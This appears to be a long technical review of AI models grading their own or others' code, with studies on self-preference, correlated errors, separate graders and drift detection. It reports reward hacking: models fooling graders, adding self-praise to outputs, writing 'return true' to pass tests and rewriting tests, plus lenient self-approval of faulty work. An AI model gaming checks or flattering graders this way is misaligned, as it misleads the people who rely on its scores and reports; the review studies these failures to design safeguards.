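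The researchers tried four prompts for the grader. Early in training, the grader rejected nearly every wrong answer with all four. Later, the model learned to get wrong answers past three of them, and its real performance suffered. The fourth prompt, which described the checks in the most detail, kept working. Training with it improved the model by roughly 20%, about as much as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

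This shows that a model can learn from its own verdicts without coming to grade itself too generously. But the researchers needed the checking program to find out which prompt was sound. A developer without one would have seen four rising rewards and had no way to tell them apart. Countdown also suits self-grading unusually well because a grader can check an answer with one short calculation, which is rarely possible for a program.

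On simple integration problems, the model also kept improving when the grader wrongly accepted about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about 10%, though false acceptances gradually increased. Simonds and colleagues then had the model invent its own practice problems as well, and it reached 43% on a university integration contest, which they report as an 8% improvement. The contest has only 20 questions, so the gain is less than two questions.

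They found GPT-4o much harder to fool than the small model, whatever the prompt. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether models will improve faster at detecting exploits than at finding them.

For tasks without a right answer, the evidence is weaker. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to both write and judge summaries, stories and answers to general questions. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

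Another model picks the winners on that benchmark, and GPT-4o compared the summaries and stories, so the gains have the same weakness as those in *Refine-n-Judge*. SERL also rewarded the judge for agreeing with the ranking that its own comparisons produced. Like a majority vote, this rewards consistency whether or not the ranking is right.

Ou and colleagues did guard against one surface feature, length. They counted only comparisons between answers of similar length, within about 20%, and gave a shorter winner more credit, because model judges tend to favour longer answers. A similar rule could keep a judge of code from rewarding length, but it would not catch a docstring that replaced code of the same length.

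### Teaching one code model to write, compare and repair

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) asked whether a model becomes a better programmer by also learning to evaluate and fix programs. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and 311 short Python tasks from MBPP. In the simpler run, the model wrote several programs per task, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed.

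The second run added two kinds of exercise made from the same programs. The first gave the model a passing program and a failing one, and the model had to pick the better one. The second gave it a failing program with its error message, and it had to write a correct program. Both adjusted the same *adapter*, a small set of added weights that the model used to write programs.

The table compares the runs after five rounds. Pass rates are in per cent.

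| Measure | Before training | Tests only | With comparison and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Unseen MBPP tasks, pass@1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| Training tasks | – | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| KL divergence from the original model | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |

The KL divergence was about 34 times as large in the second run, even though that run had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The programs used in its training shrank from an average of 185 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first round to 95 in the fifth, while those in the simpler run stayed near 180. After a sixth round, the second run passed 69.6% of attempts on its training tasks, its best result, but its HumanEval score was still below the starting point.

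The gap on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems, from one run of each kind, so it could be chance. The drift in KL divergence is much too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. The second run made more updates than the simpler one, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not control for the difference. Repair also counted twenty times as much as comparison, and they had dropped a third exercise, in which the model would have labelled single programs correct or incorrect. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing code than about grading it.

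Tests supplied every label, so the model could not gain by flattering a grader. The study suggests a different risk, that training for one role may interfere with another. Learning to give a one-letter verdict, or to write a repair in response to an error message, may disturb how the model writes ordinary programs. This need not happen. ReVeal also trained a single model in two roles and its programs improved, but it controlled which text each reward reinforced.

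### Self-praise in the output

A model trained on another model's grades can also learn to flatter the grader. The clearest example close to programming comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which the Qwen Team trained a model to imitate software environments. For example, the model might be given a terminal command and have to predict exactly what the computer would print. A language model scored each prediction against five criteria.

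During training, the model began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

The judge here was a separate part of the training system, so the model was not grading itself, and it was predicting output instead of writing programs. But a model could easily use the same trick in a comment or docstring. The trick also appeared in text with a strict format and, often, one right wording, which should leave less room for flattery than a program does.

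The Qwen Team made three changes. Where a prediction had one exact right answer, the judge had to look for an exact match and give no credit for praise. The judge received only the prediction, without the reasoning behind it. For some of the data, a program also scored the result as right or wrong, and the reward combined the judge's score and the program's at a weighting of nine to one. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but does not report how much each change reduced the praise.

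## Reports from working coding systems

Engineers who build coding products have reported that their models praise their own work, but also that models catch many bugs when they review their own code. Such reports can show that a problem occurs outside experiments. They are much weaker evidence of its cause or frequency, because engineers usually change several parts of a system at once and write about the cases they noticed. Many also work for the company that sells the product.

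### Anthropic's application builder

The most detailed report comes from Anthropic, where the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran spent several months getting Claude to build whole web applications without human help. In a March 2026 account, Rajasekaran wrote that agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents sometimes also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

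Rajasekaran divided the work among three agents, which at first ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

1. A *planner* turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
2. The generator built the application in stages, one feature at a time, and checked its own work before handing over each stage.
3. The grader opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It then scored the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.

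Before the generator wrote any code for a stage, the two agents exchanged files until they agreed on what the stage should do and how to check it. One stage, the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. A stage failed if any of the four scores fell below its minimum, so attractive design could not make up for broken functions, as it can when one grade combines the two.

The grader had the same weights as the generator, so any blind spots they shared remained. But using the application gave the grader information that reading the code would not. Applications from Anthropic's earlier systems had often looked impressive but revealed bugs when someone tried to use them.

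### A game that did not respond to input

Rajasekaran gave the full system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. The single agent's program looked about right at first. When Rajasekaran tried to play a game in it, the characters appeared on the screen but nothing responded to input. The code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this.

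The full system produced a working game with minor flaws. A character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, and one level had a wall that Rajasekaran could not get past. The system also cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* gives 20 minutes and $9 for the single agent, and six hours and $200 for the full system.

This is only one pair of runs, and they differed in more than the grader. The run with a separate grader also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features and wrote a visual style for the program, and its generator had far more time. To isolate the grader's effect, Rajasekaran would have had to keep the same planner and budget and let the generator approve its own stages.

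The logs are better evidence about self-grading. The grader found specific bugs in the generator's work, even though the generator had already checked each stage. A second copy of the model therefore found faults that the first had let through, perhaps because it had a separate context, had different instructions or used the running application.

### The separate grader was lenient too

Rajasekaran found that Claude was a poor tester without special preparation. In early runs, the grader identified real faults, then decided they were not serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. A simple rule, such as failing any stage with an open bug report, would prevent the grader from approving some work with known faults.

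Rajasekaran tuned the grader over several rounds by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that a person would not have given, and rewriting its instructions. Even then, small layout problems remained, along with bugs in deeply nested features that the grader had not tried. Rajasekaran still found it much easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. But the same person set the standard and judged the finished applications, so the comparison with the single agent is not independent.

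An earlier part of the project, on web page design, is more relevant to drift. Claude revised each page over 5 to 15 rounds, and the grader's scores generally rose before levelling off. The pages also tended to become more complex. Later versions were better on the whole, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. This could be mild over-optimisation, but the grader may also have scored those middle versions higher, since Rajasekaran does not give their scores.

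Some of the improvement in design came from giving both agents the grading criteria, rather than from the grading itself. Even the first pages, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. A line in the criteria about the best designs being "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike.

### Less to catch with a stronger model

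When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the stages and moved the grading to the end of the run. The grader became unnecessary on tasks that the new model could do reliably by itself, but it still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

One such task was to build a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The grader reported that the program looked impressive but that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The grader caught these faults by using the program, and might have overrated the features if it had judged them by appearance.

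Anthropic said in its May 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The announcement gives only the ratio, which would fit a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. The smaller fall would matter much less to a developer deciding whether to pay for a separate grader.

### Comments on 248,641 pull requests

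A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which people or programs can review before it becomes part of the project. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found 248,641 pull requests with an AI product as the author and an AI product as a reviewer. In 208,145 of these, a product reviewed its own pull request, and in 45,269 a different product did. Some had both kinds of review. Self-reviewed pull requests rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

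Four products reviewed enough pull requests of both kinds to compare. The table gives the average number of review comments per pull request.

| Reviewer | On its own product's code | On other products' code | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 | 0.27 |

Three of the four left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's code. The effect size is the absolute value of a statistic called Cliff's delta:

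$$\delta = P(x_{\text{own}} > x_{\text{other}}) - P(x_{\text{own}} < x_{\text{other}})$$

Here *x* is the number of comments on a randomly chosen pull request from each group. The value is 0 if neither group tends to have more comments, and 1 if every pull request in one group has more comments than every pull request in the other. All four values are small or negligible because most pull requests in the two groups had similar numbers of comments. The higher averages come mainly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

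These figures do not support the idea that a reviewer favours its own code, since such a reviewer would presumably criticise that code less. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) also reports an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex did not give noticeably higher grades to code labelled as their own company's. But the number of comments is a poor measure of a review's quality, because a pull request may have none either because it is sound or because the reviewer missed every bug.

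### What more comments could mean

The extra comments might reflect stricter review. A product might also be better at spotting the typical mistakes of its own generator, or have better access to the task when one company runs both the generator and the reviewer. Or the pull requests might differ, since Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match them by size, programming language or project.

Their figures allow a rough check on that last possibility. About 86% of the outside pull requests that Copilot reviewed came from Codex, and about 87% of the outside pull requests that Codex reviewed came from Copilot. If Copilot's pull requests gave any reviewer more to comment on, Codex should have left more comments on them than on its own, but it left almost the same number. This is only weak evidence, because the two products reviewed different pull requests and Codex usually leaves few comments.

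Noise is another explanation. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A developer who acts on all of them ends up with needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot happen. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this cost when it trains its Codex reviewer. If *p* is the chance that a comment is correct, the value of making it is

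$$p \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. A reviewer that comments more often could therefore be less useful, even if it finds more bugs.

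The comparison of products reviewing their own code also does not separate comments on style from reports of bugs, and the mix can vary with the product that wrote the code. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, labels its comments by type. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that on pull requests by Codex, about half of CodeRabbit's comments proposed restructuring or minor style changes, and 30% flagged possible bugs. On pull requests by Copilot, 23% proposed such changes and 49% flagged possible bugs.

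Two products can share a model, and one product can use several, so the study cannot show how a model treats code it wrote.

### Reviewers with the generator's weights

OpenAI's report addresses this point more directly because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The team concluded that the reviewer was about as effective on its own model's code as on code written by people. The figures show that people act on its comments, but they don't measure how many bugs remain in the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comments.

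A second test used problems that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a smaller share of these problems in Codex's code than in people's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. This pattern could arise because Codex and the reviewer share blind spots, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder for any reviewer to find. Testing a reviewer from another company would help distinguish these explanations. The test left out bugs that the earlier model had missed, so it probably overstates the reviewer's real performance.

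Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports a more favourable result. Its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe (Yan, 2026, *Multi-Agents*). This is evidence that a model can benefit from reviewing its own code, although Yan does not report how many of the findings people confirmed.

Yan found that the method worked best when the writer and reviewer shared no context. This agrees with the controlled measurements of self-attribution bias, but Yan offers a different explanation. After hours of work, a coding agent's conversation is full of old commands and abandoned attempts, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context avoids that clutter and can also question instructions the writer simply followed, such as a user's request for an insecure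 design.

A reviewer that starts without the specification can miss bugs. If it sees only `total > 50`, it cannot tell that the shop promised free shipping at exactly 50 euros. Cognition handles this by having Devin filter the reviewer's findings using the user's instructions. The filter also helps to stop endless rounds of review when the reviewer keeps finding new bugs. But it lets the generator influence which of its own bugs count, and Yan gives no figures on how often the generator wrongly dismisses one.

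Developers may end up with self-grading without choosing it. Free Systems also asked the two coding agents to design evaluation systems for tasks such as contract arbitration. When free to choose, both almost always appointed their own model as judge. Even when the request recommended a competitor, Claude Code appointed its own model 92% of the time, compared with 7% for the same model without Claude Code's surrounding software.

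### Loops that run until the reviewers approve

Some teams have made human review optional or banned it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex in five months. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and keeps revising until every agent reviewer approves. People may review the changes but don't have to.

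Early on, the team still spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Codex copied the patterns it found in the project, so poor ones spread. The team then wrote its preferences down as rules, and Codex now scans the code for violations, updates quality grades and proposes repairs. The slop was mostly poor structure and inconsistency, so approval by the agents did not guarantee even the tidiness people wanted. Lopopolo reports that the product has hundreds of internal users but gives no bug rates, and acknowledges that nobody knows how the code's structure will hold up over years.

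The software company StrongDM did not allow people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the agents soon began to take shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass narrow tests. They could also rewrite tests stored with the code. The team therefore switched to descriptions of what a user should be able to do, often stored outside the project, and ran the software against replicas of services such as Slack and Jira. A model now estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

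The shortcuts were reward hacking that exploited tests rather than flattering a grader. Storing the scenarios elsewhere makes them harder to exploit, but the new measure again depends on a model's judgment, and McCarthy does not report how often people agreed with that judgment.

### A bug that passed every review

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), a change to Claude Code in March was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

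Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty pull requests, along with the other code needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is too few for a general comparison of the models, but the case suggests that a model can miss a fault for reasons other than leniency toward its own code. Human reviewers missed the bug too, and it arose from the interaction of several systems in a situation that few sessions reached. Anthropic responded by giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

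## Separate graders and other remedies

Self-grading can go wrong in several ways, and each remedy addresses a different one. Giving a reviewer more of the surrounding code, as Anthropic did, helps only when the problem was that the reviewer couldn't see that code.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards the model's own reply | Fresh context | An extra call and the loss of useful history | Credit for style, shared blind spots |
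| Credit for surface features | Grading a stripped copy | The loss of comments that explain the code | Missed bugs, differences in length |
| Shared blind spots | A different model | A second model, more rejections of working code | Errors common to both models |
| Weak fault-finding | A trained critic | Training data, false alarms | Tricks that fool the critic |
| No check of what the program does | Independently written tests | The work of writing them | Cases the tests leave out |

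### Cheap changes to the grader

A fresh context removes most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated code in their own earlier replies, but it may not help the grader find many more bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and had the same model look for them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be chance. The study is also weak evidence because Song could not confirm that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited model output.

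A developer can also give the grader a copy of the program without comments, docstrings or meaningful names, and deliver the original. In Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, this removed Claude Haiku's preference for its own code without changing the pass rate. Differences in length remained, and some models still used them to guess who had written a program.

A script can easily strip the code, but the grader can't then judge readability, which needs a separate grade on the original. Stripping also leaves most false acceptances in place. GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the wrong Python programs that Moon and colleagues gave it, even though they had deleted the comments. New variable names can also change a grader's verdicts, so a developer who strips code has to check the grader's error rates again.

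Another inexpensive change is to ask the grader about one quality at a time. In Yang and colleagues' study of 20 judges, comparing answers on each quality separately reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, though the study used general questions instead of code. For code, a developer could ask about correctness alone and reject any program that fails, so that clear names can't make up for a bug, but this only works if the grader notices the bug.

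### How far different models make the same mistakes

A second model should grade code better than the model that wrote it if the two misunderstand different tasks. Lu and colleagues found support for this in logic, mathematics and knowledge questions. Checking helped most when the writer and checker came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. It also helped less when the two models' own solutions were more alike. More accurate models were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families, although they accepted more from their own.

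However, different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

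Using another company's model as the grader removes only a small part of this overlap. Agreement between two models was higher when they came from the same developer, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also overrated weaker models when judging them, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

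The overlap also appears in code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, then compared which tests each program failed. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests independently, they should have 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 failures in common on average. The actual overlap was about two standard deviations above chance, and 3.4 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Failures overlapped more between two programs by the same model than between two by different models, while changing the prompt style had almost no effect. Some of the overlap occurs because certain tests are hard for every model.

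In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers all wrote a missile-interception program from the same specification. They ran 48 programs written by coding agents on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced shared failures to particular misunderstandings.

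The most common mistake involved three points on a plane. The specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Different agents made this mistake in different programming languages. A grader with the same misconception would approve all their programs, no matter which company had built the grader.

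### Two graders that must both approve

A developer might require two graders to approve each program. The formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the chance that both accept a wrong one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between the graders' errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

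The correlation between two graders' errors is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and 1 if they err on exactly the same programs.

If two graders each accept 36.9% of wrong programs, as GPT-4o did, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.369², or 13.6%, of wrong programs. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the correlation adds 0.6 × 0.369 × 0.631, or 14.0 percentage points, and both accept 27.6%. Requiring the second approval then removes only a quarter of the false acceptances, compared with nearly two-thirds when the errors are independent.

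It also rejects more working code. The table applies the formula to 60 right and 40 wrong programs, with graders that each accept 84.7% of the right ones. The calculation uses the same correlation for right and wrong programs, though the actual correlations could differ.

| Approval needed from | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
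| One grader | 50.8 | 14.8 | 77.5% |
| Two, independent errors | 43.0 | 5.4 | 88.8% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 46.1 | 9.1 | 83.5% |
| Two, correlation 0.6 | 47.7 | 11.0 | 81.2% |

With a correlation of 0.39, at least one of the two graders rejects about 14 of the 60 working programs, up from 9 with a single grader. In a loop, the rejected programs go back for revision, which may break them.

Both correlations in the table come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. That rate is not a correlation, so it does not belong in the formula. If the only verdicts are "accept" and "reject", it is always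 100%, because two graders that are both wrong must have given the same verdict.

Adding more judges has little effect. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. For nine judges this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. On one of Kohli's three datasets the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on the other two the best member beat the panel. People disagree about many of these sentences too, so judges might overlap less on code, where running the program can settle the answer.

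Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing model families helps, using true-or-false claims. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the verdicts of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

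The formula shows why the benefit is small. For two graders that each accept 36.9% of wrong programs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptances from 22.0% to 19.7%. Lowering each grader's false acceptance rate to 25% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 13.0%. An accurate second grader therefore usually helps more than an unrelated one. Individual pairs of models jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of the false claims, so a developer has to test the pair it plans to use on programs with known faults.

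A second check can remove many bad programs even if it is not much more independent than the first. In *More with Less* (2026), two systems translated scientific programs and checked their own results. A separate model-based check then rejected 117 of the 999 outputs, all of which had passed the first check. The most common faults were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). Since the second checker was also a language model, some of its rejections may be wrong.

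The judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) wrongly rejected programs because they misread statements, criticized code they had not seen, or marked programs down for reasons unrelated to correctness. Longer instructions do not reliably prevent wrong rejections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts could make reviewers more critical of correct code.

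### Whether a second model improves the code

A grader that finds more bugs is useful only if the code improves. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether review improved code on 116 medium and hard contest problems published after the models' training. One model wrote a program. A reviewer then read the problem and the program, without running anything, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The researchers scored the result with hidden tests. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

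| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.5's programs improved by 18 percentage points when Opus reviewed them, and by 13 when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. Most of the gain therefore came from having any review at all. Using Opus as the reviewer added only six tasks, too few to attribute to the change of model with much confidence.

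When the roles were reversed and GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. When Opus reviewed its own programs, it repaired 3 and broke 3. A stronger programmer's code mostly works already, so a weaker reviewer has more chances to break a program than to repair one.

The most successful pairing, a GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Opus, cost $0.44 per task and passed 89.7% of the time. Opus on its own cost $0.23 and passed 91.4%, so a developer with access to both models would have done better to let Opus write the code. Because reviewers returned whole programs, the results don't show whether they found faults in the draft or solved the problem again.

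Song's study is more favourable to mixing models, though it measured errors found rather than improvements to code. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The two models noticed somewhat different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for two sessions of the same model. However, the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

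Some models may hardly need a separate grader. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same way. They approved 83 of the 262 rewrites that had changed the behaviour (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own faults, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. The model that changed the behaviour most often, in 65% of cases, caught every change. A developer therefore cannot tell from how well a model writes code whether it can review its own work. Before paying for a second model, the developer could test the first on code with known faults and count how many it misses.

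### Trained critics

Another approach is to train a model to find faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is an early example for code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, and OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write criticism that caught such bugs. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist.

The most direct test of whether such criticism improves programs is JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, set up the following loop:

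1. The generator answers a programming, mathematics or instruction-following task.
2. A separate judge, trained for grading, scores the answer and writes a critique.
3. The generator revises its answer or leaves it as it is, for up to nine rounds.
4. The judge picks the best version.

They compared the result with a single answer and with the judge's choice from ten independent answers. Six judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could write critiques, but none beat both alternatives in any of the three kinds of task. Their average scores relative to the better alternative ranged from 0.94 to 0.996, where 1 means equally good.

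The judges were also poor at choosing between finished programs. Zhou and colleagues measured this as

$$h = \frac{J - G}{B - G}$$

where *J* is the pass rate of the programs the judge picked, *G* that of the generator's single most likely answers, and *B* the rate with the best possible choices. If these are 67%, 70% and 85%, then *h* is −0.2, and the developer would do better without the judge. On code, the average was negative for most judges. Larger judges helped more on mathematics but not on code.

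Training a separate judge did not remove the problem that self-grading loops have. Like the graders in earlier experiments, the judges were swayed by style. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges gave high scores to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow. Judges also objected to minor style issues in correct answers, and some of the resulting revisions made those answers wrong.

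These judges are now old models, trained mainly to follow instructions. The 18-point gain from Opus's reviews shows that a newer model can improve code by reading it, without special training. But Opus wrote the corrected programs itself, so the gain does not show that its criticism would have helped GPT-5.5 repair the code.

Training can also make a grader too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training, mostly for mathematics, describes one reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 60 out of 100 programs were correct, a loop with those rates would accept fewer than one wrong program but send about 24 correct ones back for revision.

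Simple tricks can also make separate graders accept wrong answers. The same review reports that opening an answer with a generic phrase about reasoning, or submitting a single symbol, raised the false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably less vulnerable to them. A generator trained against a separate grader for long enough may therefore find such a trick, as one did when Rentschler and Roberts trained it with other models' grades.

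### Tests that somebody else wrote

The graders discussed so far all read the program without running it. Running it gives information that doesn't depend on how the code looks, but tests written by the generator can repeat its misunderstanding. Independent tests are based on a separate reading of the task. For example, a shop manager who knows the delivery policy would test an order of exactly 50 euros, and `free_shipping` would fail. In the self-debugging experiments, a benchmark's tests helped all four models where the models' own tests had done harm.

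The main drawback is the labour required. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Code to Courtroom* that people have to design thorough tests and prepare an environment in which the code can run. A developer does not have to do this for every task. In Rentschler and Roberts's training experiments, known answers for a tenth of the prompts were enough to keep accuracy stable.

Having a different model write the tests takes less labour than having a person write them, but the tests are less independent. Different models' programs can fail on the same edge cases, and the models' tests are likely to omit those cases too. Even human testers can share a mistake if they work from the same unclear specification. In the missile-interception experiment, the specification left open how to measure certain angles, and some programs failed because they used a different method from the reference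 program. Only the person who set the task can resolve such an ambiguity without guessing.

A program can pass independent tests and still be wrong. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced 212 changes to open-source projects with model-written versions, reran the projects' tests where the code compiled, and inspected the code by hand. Some of the code was wrong despite a high pass rate.

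When nobody has written the expected outputs, a developer can run several programs on the same input and use the answer that most of them give. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five programs, the vote achieved about a quarter of the gain expected from independent failures.

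Ron and colleagues report a larger benefit. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, the average for single programs would be about 173 without one program that had 10,469 failures. Voting worked well against an error that only one program made, but much less well against the mistake about circles.

A formal specification goes further than a list of examples by stating precisely what a program must do, so that software can check the program against it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) tested a system called Astrogator on 1,260 model-written programs for configuring computers. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and 70 of the 926 incorrect ones. Most of those 70 would have worked under assumptions about the computer that did not hold in the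 tests. Astrogator gives no credit for comments or names. However, the researchers had to write each specification by hand, and a specification can also contain a misunderstanding.

### Detecting drift while the loop runs

No remedy guarantees that a rising grade means better code, so a developer who keeps a self-grading loop needs a way to notice when the two separate. The following procedure works with any grader:

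1. Before the loop starts, set aside tests for a collection of tasks, and keep them away from both generator and grader.
2. After every round, save each program, its self-assigned score and its result on the hidden tests.
3. Stop the loop when the average score keeps rising but the pass rate levels off or falls.
4. Go back to the round with the highest pass rate instead of keeping the last one.

Suppose a loop revises programs for 300 tasks. The average self-score rises from 7.1 to 9.0, but the number of programs that pass the hidden tests falls from 210 (70%) to 195 (65%). The developer has to decide whether this drop could be due to chance.

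The answer depends on which programs changed. In this example, 9 wrong programs became right and 24 right ones became wrong. The other 267 gave the same result before and after, so they say nothing about whether revision does more good or harm. *McNemar's test* uses only the 33 that changed. If revision were as likely to repair a program as to break one, they would split like 33 tosses of a coin. With *b* programs broken and *c* repaired, the test calculates

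$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{24 - 9}{\sqrt{33}} \approx 2.6$$

The split is 2.6 standard deviations from an even one. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.009). The exact version of the test, which Xiang and colleagues used for their reviews, counts the coin tosses directly and gives about 1.4%. Either way, the developer has good reason to think the loop is doing harm.

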